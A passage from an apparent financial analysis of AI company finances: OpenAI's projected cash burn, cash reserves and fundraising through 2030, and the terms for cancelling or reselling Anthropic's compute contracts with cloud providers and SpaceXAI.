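OpenAI is in a weaker position. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. In February it had forecast $25 billion for 2026, after using $8 billion in 2025. It had more than $100 billion at the end of September, according to 杨, and a source told Forlini in December that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet.

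If OpenAI used up $40 billion a year, its $130 billion in cash would last more than three years. But the $40 billion figure assumes that revenue reaches about $105 billion in 2027, twice the current run rate. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and costs did not change, OpenAI would use up $95 billion a year, and its cash would last about 16 months. Some costs would fall if customers used fewer tokens than planned, so it would use up somewhere between $40 billion and $95 billion a year.

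OpenAI needs new money even if its plans work. In September it forecast that it would use up $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. Subtracting the $45 billion for 2026 leaves $233 billion for 2027 through 2030, over $100 billion more than OpenAI has. The $20 billion it is now trying to raise would cover six months of its planned spending for 2027. Forlini reports that OpenAI is struggling to raise it, although the company has lowered the amount and the valuation it wants.

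### Cancelling or reselling capacity

Sean points out that Anthropic starts paying the three clouds only as they deliver capacity. A late data centre therefore delays those payments too, though it may also force Anthropic to buy more short-term computing.

The SpaceXAI contracts are more flexible. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity arrives in December 2026. It could give notice on one contract after January 2027 and on the other after March, and stop paying three months after giving notice. In the flat-revenue example, saving even a quarter of that $37 billion would turn the first year's loss into a small profit.

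SpaceXAI can also give notice to end the agreement. It sells its own coding agent, so it might want the computers back when demand for such agents is strongest. Anthropic would then have to replace the capacity at the market price.

A provider with spare capacity might be able to rent it out, if its contracts allow this. Resale would work well for a provider that had lost customers to a rival, because the rival would need more capacity, but badly if demand for AI had fallen everywhere. In early December 2026, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If Anthropic had agreed to pay $10 billion for capacity and could rent it out for only $6 billion, it would still lose $4 billion, while a competitor that signed later would get the same computing at the lower price.
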